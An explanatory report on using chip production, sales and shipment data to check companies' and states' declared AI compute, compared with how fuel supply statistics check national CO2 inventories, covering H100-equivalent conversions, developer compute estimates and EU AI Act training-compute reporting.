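# Checking declared AI compute against chip production, sales and shipment data

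## AI chips, their makers and their owners

AI compute is the computing capacity that companies and states use to train and run AI models. It comes from AI chips, which are processors built to do huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. Companies tell investors and customers how much AI compute they have, and governments may one day have to declare theirs to each other. Could factory, sales and shipping records show that such a statement is wrong?

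Climate accounting has a similar check, the reference approach, which compares a country's reported CO2 emissions with the fuel it produced and imported. In one respect, chips look easier to check than fuel, because so few companies can make them. The notes to a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describe how concentrated the industry is. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others), has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print them. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Most AI chips are made with a process that probably only two or three plants support, and their large HBM capacity makes them easy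 to distinguish from phone chips made on similar production lines.

The notes conclude that this chain "would be relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate". That may well be right under the treaty they describe, which would let monitors watch production directly, but outsiders today have only what the companies choose or are required to publish. Huawei has also had its Ascend chips built through a separate chain since US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of the AI chips of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps public databases on AI hardware, and most of the world totals in circulation are its estimates.

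### One chip from design to use

Nvidia designs AI chips such as the B200, from its Blackwell generation, and sends the designs to TSMC, which etches the processor dies onto silicon wafers. Some dies on every wafer fail, so the number of wafers alone doesn't give the number of chips. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the memory and ships it to TSMC, which joins the memory and dies into one unit. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS.

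Confusing dies with chips can throw off a count by a factor of two, because each B200 contains two dies. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI points out that Huang was counting dies, and that the number of chips was three million.

The packaged chip goes into a device, the device into a server and the server into a data-centre rack, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Nvidia sells some finished servers itself. A 2023 estimate attributed about a fifth of its data-centre revenue for the H100, from the generation before Blackwell, to these servers, with firms such as Dell and Supermicro assembling or selling most of the rest. Most Blackwell chips ship in racks of 72.

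The rack then goes to a buyer, either directly or through a distributor. Suppose the buyer is Microsoft. Microsoft can run its own services on the chips or rent them out over a network, and one of its customers is OpenAI, which trains and serves models on hardware it never takes possession of. Every one of these steps leaves some record:

| Step | Record | Who holds it | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
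| Design | Orders to the foundry, sales by product | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei | Revenue by division, each quarter, from listed companies |
| Fabrication | Wafers processed for each customer, share of working dies | TSMC; SMIC in China | Company revenue, remarks on capacity |
| Memory | HBM stacks shipped to each customer | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Company revenue, remarks on demand |
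| Packaging | Finished and tested chips | Mostly TSMC | Analysts' estimates of each customer's allocation |
| Server assembly | Parts lists, serial numbers | Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro and others | Server revenue |
| Distribution | Invoices, shipping papers, customs declarations | Distributors, carriers, customs offices | Trade statistics by type of goods |
| Ownership | Asset registers, building and power contracts | Cloud companies, other data-centre owners | Capital spending, satellite images of sites |
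| Cloud rental | Contracts, usage logs | The cloud company and its customer | Occasional announcements |
| AI development | Logs of training runs and of use | OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers | Occasional statements of capacity |

Few entries in the last column are chip counts. Most are amounts of money, and converting them to chips requires estimating a price. Chips also become harder to trace as they move from production to use. After assembly, a chip crosses borders inside a server, and the customs form may describe only the server. Once installed, it can change users without moving, because a rental involves no shipment. Some chips are smuggled and disappear from the records altogether.

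Evidence of other designers' chips appears in different places. Google designs the architecture of the TPU, but Broadcom, another chip company, does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells the finished product to Google. Google publishes no TPU volumes, so counts of TPUs start from Broadcom's accounts. Those accounts will soon cover more customers, as CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, from September 2026, reports Broadcom shipping OpenAI's first chip as well. Amazon's chips are even harder to count because Amazon owns Annapurna Labs, the firm that designs its Trainium chips, and rents the chips out through its own cloud, so the usual sale from chip vendor to data-centre owner never happens. Epoch AI is least confident in its estimates for Amazon and most confident in those for Nvidia, which reports its AI computing revenue every quarter and has occasionally disclosed unit totals.

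### Operations per second and the H100-equivalent

A chip's speed is the number of arithmetic operations it can perform each second, usually written FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). The compute that went into a particular model is the total number of operations performed, which equals the chips' combined peak speed multiplied by the running time and by the fraction of peak speed that the program achieves. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, as do 5,000 running for 180 days at the same percentage.

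Supply records are evidence of the rate at which chips can perform operations, but they give only an upper limit on the total, the number the chips could have performed running at full speed since delivery. This limitation matters because several governments attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set total of operations, and shipping records cannot show whether a data centre spent several months on one very large training run or on answering customers' questions.

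Chips differ so much in speed that a bare number of them means little. The usual remedy is to convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia slowed the H20 down heavily so that it could sell the chip in China under US export rules. In Epoch AI's table of quarterly sales, an H20 counts for about 0.15 H100e, and an A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, for about 0.32. A company with a million AI chips could therefore own anything from about 150,000 to 2.3 million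 H100e.

These ratios come from specification sheets, and real programs seldom reach the listed speeds, in large part because of memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, which helps with many tasks, but both chips count as exactly one H100e because their peak arithmetic speed is the same. The choice of measure also affects world totals. Capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold in a year, but Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, using an index that also includes memory and the links between chips.

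For some chips, even the specifications are uncertain. Published figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and there is no published 8-bit figure for the newer 910C. Josh You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, assumed that the 910C's 8-bit speed is about double its 16-bit speed, as is common for AI chips. This assumption is sensible, but the conversion is still least reliable for Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, whose output a foreign government would presumably most want to check.

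Errors in chip specifications matter less for comparing records with declarations than for judging what a developer can do with its chips. If a company declares its chips by model and number, both sides of the comparison can use the same specification sheet, so an error in the sheet cancels out. The comparison is harder when the declaration uses another unit. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in electrical power, at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into roughly 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e. A gigawatt therefore represented about half a million H100e in 2023 and about 900,000 in 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so anyone checking a declaration in gigawatts has to know how old the chips are.

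### The world total

Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million H100e were running by then, assuming chips take three months to get from sale to operation, though the delay could be longer. The number of individual chips shipped was also roughly 20 million, but this is a coincidence, because weaker chips, such as Google's older TPUs and the A100, offset the more powerful Blackwells.

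Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and over 66% of the computing capacity. For the last quarter of 2025 alone, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments by designer:

| Designer | Shipped, Q4 2025 (H100e) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

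In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Josh You found that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived and ChatGPT had just set off the rush for chips. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and suggests they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by July 2026. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing capacity of 2 million H100s. That was 65% more chips than in the previous quarter but twice the capacity, because the newer chips are faster.

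If sales have kept growing at the 2.5-fold pace from the 4.5 million H100e sold in late 2025, the cumulative total passed 40 million by the end of September 2026. This extrapolation rests on uncertain estimates. Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for individual estimates extend from the middle value by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The database also leaves out smaller designers and does not subtract chips that have worn out or been scrapped. Because sales are growing so fast, those chips hardly affect the total yet, but they would if growth stopped.

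Rapid growth makes any check sensitive to timing. When a company's chip purchases more than double every year, a large part of what it owns arrived in the last few months, and some of it is not yet installed. Two accurate counts of the same company's chips, taken one quarter apart, can differ by a fifth or more.

### Owners and users

By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most because of its TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, customs records and domestic production figures suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

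The best-known AI developers are mostly missing from the list of owners. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company whose business is renting out AI chips. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab draw on their parent companies' chips and share them with search, advertising and, in Google's case, cloud customers. SpaceX owns large data centres and rents part of them to Anthropic and even to Google. The estimates of compute in use at the end of 2025 were:

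| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, well over a third of what was probably running worldwide at the time. The range is narrowest for SpaceXAI, which ran its own data centres, and widest in proportion for DeepMind and Meta, where outsiders don't know how the parent company divides its chips.

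Most of the 1.7 million H100e that OpenAI uses belong to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Adding owners' and users' declared totals would therefore count the same chips twice, even if both declarations were accurate. Sales and shipping records show who owns the chips, so they can be used to check a statement by Microsoft about its own data centres fairly directly. Checking a statement by OpenAI would also require the rental contracts.

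## How fuel supply statistics check reported emissions

The UN climate convention's reporting guidelines ask each country to calculate its CO2 from fossil fuels in two ways. The country's main figure comes from the sectoral approach, which adds up what power stations, factories, vehicles and homes burned. The reference approach uses the country's fuel supply instead and needs no information about who burned the fuel. If the two totals differ by more than a small amount, the country should explain why.

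Once a fuel enters a national economy, its carbon either stays in products, fuel stocks or ash, or burns and goes into the air, according to EPA's *IPCC Reference Approach for Estimating CO2 Emissions from Fossil Fuel Combustion* (2024), an annex to the US emissions inventory. A statistician who knows how much carbon came in and how much remains can therefore estimate how much burned without surveying power stations. The GHG Institute, which trains people to compile and review inventories, points out in *Basic Emission Processes* that anyone with a country's basic energy balance, the standard table of its fuel supply and use, can do the calculation quickly.

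### From fuel supply to CO2

Treanton, Ibitoye and colleagues (2006), in *Approche de référence*, set out the calculation for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel on the subject. It begins with the apparent consumption of each fuel:

Apparent consumption = production + imports − exports − international bunkers − additions to stocks

International bunkers are the fuel that ships and aircraft take on for journeys abroad, which countries leave out of their national totals. If a country runs down its stocks, the stock change is negative, and subtracting it raises apparent consumption.

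The account includes production only for primary fuels, which are found in nature, such as coal, crude oil and natural gas. Gasoline is made from crude oil whose carbon is already in the account, so adding a refinery's output would count that carbon twice. Gasoline enters only through trade, bunkers and stock changes, so its apparent consumption can be negative. In the US account for 2022 it was about −1,335 trillion British thermal units (Btu), because the country exported far more gasoline than it imported. The crude oil used to make those exports is included on another line, and the negative number subtracts its carbon from the total.

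The rest of the calculation turns fuel into CO2:

CO2 = sum over all fuels of (apparent consumption × heat content × carbon content − excluded carbon) × fraction oxidised × 44/12

Heat content converts tonnes, barrels or cubic feet into energy. This step is useful because the carbon in a tonne of coal varies a great deal with the coal's ash, hydrogen and oxygen, while the carbon per unit of energy varies much less. Excluded carbon is the carbon in fuel that people use as a material. Road builders lay bitumen, chemical plants make plastics from naphtha, and steelmakers use coke to remove the oxygen from iron ore. Some of this carbon stays in the product, and some reaches the air, but inventories count those emissions under industrial processes, so they must be subtracted here. The fraction oxidised allows for carbon left in soot and ash. Its default value is 1, which assumes complete burning.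 The factor 44/12 is the ratio of the weight of a CO2 molecule to the weight of its carbon atom.

US natural gas in 2022 makes a fairly clean example, since there is no refinery in the way:

| Item | Trillion cubic feet | Btu per cubic foot | Trillion Btu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 35.86 | 1,036 | +37,152.0 |
| Imports | 3.02 | 1,025 | +3,099.8 |
| Exports | 6.90 | 1,009 | −6,966.0 |
| Drawn from stocks | 0.28 | 1,036 | +290.6 |
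| Used in making steel and ammonia, counted elsewhere | 0.40 | 1,036 | −419.1 |
| Use in US territories | 0.05 | 1,036 | +51.5 |
| Apparent consumption | | | 33,209 |

Each trillion Btu of gas contains about 14,430 tonnes of carbon, so the total is 479 million tonnes of carbon, or 1,757 million tonnes of CO2. Products made from gas retain carbon equivalent to 24.8 million tonnes of CO2. EPA assumes all the rest burned, which gives emissions of 1,732.5 million tonnes. The sectoral approach gave 1,717 million tonnes for the same year, so the two estimates differ by 0.9%.

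The IPCC's procedure is to add up the physical quantities and then convert the sum to energy. EPA instead converts each flow separately, using the heat contents in the table, because exported gas holds a little less energy per cubic foot than gas from US wells. Applying 1,036 Btu per cubic foot to every flow would have lowered apparent consumption by about 0.5%, which is more than half the size of the gap that the check found.

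### How far apart the two totals usually are

On the sectoral side, US statisticians collect figures on what different kinds of users consumed. Coal, for instance, comes in separate series for homes, commerce, coking plants, other industry and transport, and the compilers update the carbon values for each every year. The reference approach sorts the same coal by rank, from anthracite down to lignite, and relies partly on default values. The results for 2022 were:

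| Fuel | Energy, sectoral (trillion Btu) | Energy, reference | Difference | CO2, sectoral (million tonnes) | CO2, reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 9,437 | 9,385 | −0.6% | 903 | 896 | −0.8% |
| Natural gas | 32,984 | 33,209 | +0.7% | 1,717 | 1,733 | +0.9% |
| Petroleum | 34,155 | 33,455 | −2.0% | 2,171 | 2,206 | +1.6% |
| Municipal waste | not compared | not compared | | 12 | 12 | 0.0% |
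| Total | 76,576 | 76,049 | −0.7% | 4,803 | 4,847 | +0.9% |

The CO2 totals agree closely, never differing by more than 1.4% in the 13 years between 1990 and 2022 for which EPA prints a comparison. But the 0.9% difference for 2022 still amounts to 44 million tonnes, roughly what Norway emits in a year.

In the petroleum row, the reference approach shows less oil than the sectoral approach but more CO2, so it must use a higher carbon content per unit of energy. EPA's 2022 edition of the same annex explains that US crude comes from many sources and that nobody regularly collects data on its carbon content, whereas the carbon content of gasoline or diesel is better known. EPA considers the sectoral approach more accurate for reasons like this. The United States has put its effort into detailed consumption data, so when the totals disagree, the error may well be in the reference approach.

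Totals can also agree because errors cancel. For 2000, the reference approach gave 63 million tonnes less CO2 from coal than the sectoral approach, and 53 million tonnes more from oil and gas. The totals differed by 0.2%, even though the coal figures differed by 3%.

In the reporting tables used before the Paris Agreement's rules took over, countries had to explain any difference between the two results of more than 2% of CO2 emissions, according to the GHG Institute's *CRF Tables*. They had to state the cause and point to the chapter of their inventory report with the details. Under the Paris rules, which governments adopted in 2018, countries are still asked to compare the two results and report the outcome.

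A 2% threshold is strict for statistics of this quality. Treanton and colleagues put the usual gap at 5% or less, and they report expert estimates that the supply data for a single fuel are uncertain by about ±5% in countries with good statistical systems and ±10% elsewhere. Because a country can exceed the threshold without anyone having done anything wrong, it only has to explain the gap and is not presumed to have cheated.

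### Innocent explanations

Most known causes of discrepancies do not involve concealment. They include conversion factors, as with crude oil, and timing. If a factory buys coal in December and burns it in February, supply statistics may count it in the earlier year and a consumption survey in the later one. National stock figures often omit fuel that final users store on site.

Statistical agencies also revise their data. EPA found that differences between the reference and sectoral approaches tend to be largest for the most recent two or three years of the US inventory, and that they shrink as the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US energy statistics agency, corrects its figures. The results for 2020 only partly fit this pattern. In the 2022 edition, the reference approach was 1.2% below the sectoral approach on energy for 2020, and in the 2024 edition the difference was 0.2%.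 But the difference in CO2 grew from 0.3% to 1.4%, mostly because of petroleum, so better data on quantities evidently didn't settle how much carbon the oil contained.

Other gaps come from fuel that changes category. A coking plant turns coal into coke and gives off a gas, which it may burn itself or sell. The sectoral total will be wrong if the plant reports coal it burned for heat as coal it converted, or if the survey misses the gas. Refineries also rarely report outputs that weigh exactly the same as their inputs. The reference approach deliberately leaves out some small flows, such as the lubricating oil that two-stroke engines burn, because tracking them would complicate a simple method.

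The direction of a gap gives some indication of its cause. In principle the reference approach should give the higher figure, since some fuel leaks or evaporates before anyone can burn it. For US natural gas, the reference figure was higher in all 13 years, by between 0.3% and 0.9%. Leaks from pipes would have that effect, though EPA doesn't say how much of the difference they explain. Fuel that users burn without declaring it would push the gap the same way. For US coal, the sectoral figure was higher in every one of those years. Differences in how the two methods classify coal, and in the carbon values they assign to it, are a much more likely reason than the country burning more coal than it had. A steady bias like these usually has a cause that someone can find, and Treanton and colleagues advise investigating small gaps that always point the same way, as well as large ones that appear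 at random.

The reference approach is less reliable for countries that export most of the fuel they produce, because their consumption is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose a country pumps 100 million tonnes of oil and exports 90 million. If each figure could be off by 5%, and the errors are independent, the 10 million tonnes left at home could be off by almost 7 million. The approach would then be a weak check on that country's reported emissions, even if its production and export data were as accurate as other countries'.

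### Ukraine, New Zealand and China

The check caught an accounting mistake in Ukraine's inventory for 2004. The reference and sectoral approaches differed by 11.0% on CO2 and by 40.5% on fuel, according to the GHG Institute's *Review Report for Ukraine*, which reproduces the expert review team's findings. Much of the fuel gap arose because Ukraine had left fuel used as feedstock and for other non-energy purposes in its apparent consumption, so it was comparing all the fuel supplied with only the fuel burned.

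The reviewers didn't think this explained the whole gap. They suggested that mistakes in the underlying statistical forms might account for the rest, and told Ukraine to investigate, fill in the missing years of its reference series and check the forms before using them. They also noticed that some figures in the inventory, such as jet fuel for aviation, differed significantly from those Ukraine had sent to the International Energy Agency. They did not say that Ukraine was hiding emissions, or which sector was at fault. They couldn't have learned that from the comparison, because the reference approach gives a total for each fuel with no breakdown by user. The gap would have looked the same whether steelworks or power stations had burned more coal than they reported.

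New Zealand's two CO2 totals for the same year were much closer, with the sectoral approach giving 1.4% less than the reference approach, inside the 2% line. A reviewer who checked only the totals would have missed larger differences for individual fuels. The GHG Institute's *Review Report for New Zealand* lists CO2 differences of 7.4% for gas and −4.4% for coal and other solid fuels, which partly offset each other. The gaps in energy were much larger, at 9.9% for liquid fuels, 25.9% for solid fuels and 35.8% for gas. New Zealand supplied explanations. Its industry makes methanol from natural gas and uses coal as a raw material in steelmaking, so non-energy use probably explains much of the difference there too.

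Official sources in China, the world's largest emitter, disagreed about how much coal the country used. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The Gigatonne Gap in China's Carbon Dioxide Inventories*, calculated emissions for 2010 once from the national energy statistics and once by adding up the provincial statistics. The provincial total was higher by 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2, about as much as Japan emitted in a year. The two sets of statistics differed mainly in how much coal they recorded for coal washing and manufacturing. This comparison of two consumption accounts showed that at least one was badly wrong, but it couldn't establish which was closer to the truth.

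Three years later, some of the same researchers estimated China's emissions in *Reduced Carbon Emission Estimates from Fossil Fuel Combustion and Cement Production in China* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2015). They used apparent consumption because they reasoned that officials have less room to adjust figures for production and trade than figures for use. They found that China had consumed 10% more energy between 2000 and 2012 than its national statistics reported. They also measured the carbon in Chinese coal and found that a tonne released about 40% less CO2 than the IPCC's default value implied, largely because the coal was of poor quality. This more than offset the extra consumption, and their estimate for 2013, which included cement, was about 9.1 billion tonnes of CO2, 14% lower than earlier inventories.

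The supply records raised the fuel total, but the laboratory measurements lowered the emissions estimate by more than the extra fuel raised it. If the researchers had combined their higher fuel total with the default carbon value, they would have overstated China's emissions considerably.

### How independent the check is

The IPCC's guidelines describe the reference approach as a second, independent estimate. Its method is independent, but it often shares data with the sectoral approach. The clearest example in the US inventory is municipal waste, which contains plastics and tyres made from fossil fuels. No supply statistics exist for this waste, so EPA uses the sectoral estimate in both approaches. The difference between them is therefore 0.0% every year, however large the error in the estimate.

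Waste is a tiny part of the total, but the two approaches overlap in other ways too. EPA takes the supply figures for the reference approach from the EIA, whose consumption statistics also feed the sectoral approach. The feedstocks that EPA subtracts from supply are the ones its own inventory counts under industrial processes. In many countries, Treanton and colleagues note, the sectoral approach itself uses figures for the fuel supplied to each sector, because nobody measures what the sector burned. The comparison in those countries mostly tests whether the statisticians divided up the supply without losing any of it. It catches mistakes like Ukraine's, but an error in the supply figure enters both calculations and doesn't show up in the gap between them. A gap of 1% is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

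The clearest example is coal that is never recorded. In some countries, individuals and small producers dig coal for their own use and report it to no one. If a power station burns coal from a registered mine and fails to declare it, the omission will show up in a comparison with the mine's recorded output. But when villagers burn coal they dug themselves, both the production and the consumption are missing from the statistics, so the two approaches can agree exactly on a total that is too low.

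The same would happen if a government falsified its energy statistics consistently, since it usually compiles both estimates itself. Exporting countries' records of what they shipped can help, but they don't cover fuel that a country mines and burns at home. For AI chips, a balance of production, trade and stocks would be harder to falsify in most of the world, because the supply records belong largely to Nvidia, TSMC and other firms that the declaring party doesn't control. China's domestic chips are the exception, since Chinese firms both make and use them.

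## What companies and states declare, and what a chip count can test

AI compute has no common reporting form, so companies and governments describe theirs in whatever unit suits them. Countries, by contrast, report their CO2 in tonnes, using common forms and definitions. Most statements about compute give the number of chips held, their capacity in operations per second, the electrical power they draw, or the total operations used to train a model. Someone with a good count of chips could test a declared number of chips fairly directly. Testing the others would take extra information, and total operations would take the most.

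### Chips, speed and power

SpaceX gave a chip count in the revised prospectus for its stock market listing. According to a passage quoted in Robonomics's *SpaceX*, the company rents Anthropic the computing capacity of about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. This count doesn't establish total computing power because the passage doesn't specify the GPU models, and Nvidia's GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

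Meta forecast that it would end 2024 with computing capacity equivalent to 600,000 H100s. China's government publishes a national total in operations per second. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. That threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed but 51,000 at their 8-bit speed, so a capacity figure means little until the number format is known. The order is no longer in force (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*).

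OpenAI reports its compute as electrical power, for example 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. SpaceX does too. Its finance chief said that its "nameplate compute" grew from 400 megawatts in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.0 gigawatt in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bavto (2026). Epoch AI estimates that each H100 accounts for about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network, and each GB200 for about 2,090. By these estimates, a gigawatt is about 690,000 H100e if the chips are H100s and about 1.2 million if they are GB200s.

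It is also unclear whether the figure covers only the computers (IT power) or the whole site, including cooling, which can draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as the computers alone. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI means IT power. If OpenAI means the whole site, its 1.9 gigawatts represent just over 1 million H100e instead of 1.7 million.

### The EU's reporting rules

The clearest legal duty now in force concerns the total operations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has passed or will pass that threshold. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024), providers of smaller models must also document the compute, time and energy used in training, although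 many open-source models are exempt.

Companies can comply by filling in the *Model Documentation Form* with the total operations to two significant figures, the length of training in days, the energy in megawatt-hours, and the "hardware days" (one chip working for one day) for each type of chip. They give these figures to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, only on request, and the AI Office must keep them confidential. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also keep old versions of this documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market, according to the *Transparency Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of part of the code.

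The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies with models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

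The rules are about models, and the form has no field for the number of chips a company owns or rents. A developer could fill it in accurately for every model it sells, and the AI Office still wouldn't know how many chips the developer has.

The public knows less than the AI Office can find out. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They found no indication of the training chips for more than 40% of the models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used chips from several designers, but neither discloses which chips trained which model.

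### From chips to total operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual conversion:

Total operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation (the fraction of peak speed achieved) × time in seconds

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them running at 35% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) perform:

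100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations

That is 27 times the EU's threshold, which these chips would pass in a little over three days.

Only the number of chips and their peak speeds can come from supply records and specification sheets. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training at 20% to 60% and the length of most leading training runs at two to four months. The same 100,000 chips, which run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, give quite different totals across those ranges:

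| Change to the example | Total operations |
|---|---|
| None (16-bit, 35%, 90 days) | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 20% utilisation | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 60% utilisation | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 60 days | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 120 days | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit numbers | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-bit, 20%, 60 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit, 60%, 120 days | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

The highest total is 12 times the lowest, so even a perfect count of chips leaves the size of a training run very uncertain.

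Mixing number formats can easily introduce a further twofold error. The H100e is defined by 8-bit speed, while the Commission's worked example for the H100 uses 16-bit speed. Utilisation of 35% at 16 bits is 17.5% of the 8-bit peak, so multiplying the 8-bit speed by the 16-bit percentage gives twice the correct figure.

A regulator can also use the formula to test whether the entries on one form are consistent. The Model Documentation Form's sample entries include 400,000 A100 days, 200,000 H100 days and a total of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, though they weren't meant to describe a single model. If a company did submit them together, its chips could have performed at most 2.7 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations, so the declared total would require 87% utilisation. That is well above the usual range, and the AI Office would have good reason to ask about it. One innocent explanation would be that the H100s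 used 8-bit numbers, which would lower the required utilisation to 54%.

Another estimate starts from the model instead of the hardware. Training a typical language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which would need about 78 days at 35% utilisation to perform that many, so the two estimates are consistent. The two methods can differ by a factor of two even when nobody cheats. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a disagreement of more than tenfold as evidence that a company has broken the rules.

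They also point out that this check is weak because all the figures come from the developer. A company that invents a consistent set of numbers will pass. Chip records are useful because they come from someone else, but they cover only one term in the formula.

### Exaggerated claims and hidden chips

If 100,000 H100s ran nonstop at full speed for 90 days, they would perform 7.7 × 10²⁶ 16-bit operations, or 1.5 × 10²⁷ 8-bit ones. No real program reaches these totals. A company that had access only to those chips and claimed a 90-day run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations would therefore be wrong, and a checker could establish this without knowing anything about the company's software.

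Chip supply can refute an exaggerated claim because nobody can compute on chips that don't exist. This test needs a high estimate of supply, which counts every chip the company could have used, including rented and smuggled ones. A test for under-declaration needs a low estimate, which counts only chips that almost certainly reached the company. Suppose the records put a company's holdings between 400,000 and 600,000 H100e. A declaration of 800,000 is too high and one of 300,000 looks too low, but the checker can't tell from the records whether 450,000 or 550,000 is more accurate.

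A chip count is weaker evidence when a declaration looks too low than when it looks too high. The missing chips may be hidden, but they may also be in a warehouse, broken, or sold to someone else. The count gives a reason to investigate but cannot settle the matter by itself. This is a problem for regulators, because a company or state facing a limit on its compute has a motive to declare too little. Companies seeking investment have a motive to declare too much, which is easier to detect from supply records.

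A chip count is a poor guide to how the chips were used. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train frontier models there. The largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 chips. Meta also runs large systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that these and other parts of Meta's core business used about half of its working AI compute at the end of 2025.

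Declared training totals will always leave most of a large fleet's work unexplained, so a large gap between what a company's chips could have done and what it declares for its models is normal. A fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, working for a year at 35% utilisation, could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁸ 16-bit operations, equal to 1,900 training runs at the EU's threshold. Much of that capacity serves customers. The Commission's guidelines also let providers leave out safety tests, failed experiments whose results they discard, and the training of auxiliary models, though they must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including the samples they throw away.

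A national chip balance cannot reveal a single undeclared run near the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. About 3,700 H100s can perform that many operations in 90 days at 35% utilisation. That is roughly 0.02% of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025, far less than the error in any estimate of the total.

### Rented, idle and unbuilt capacity

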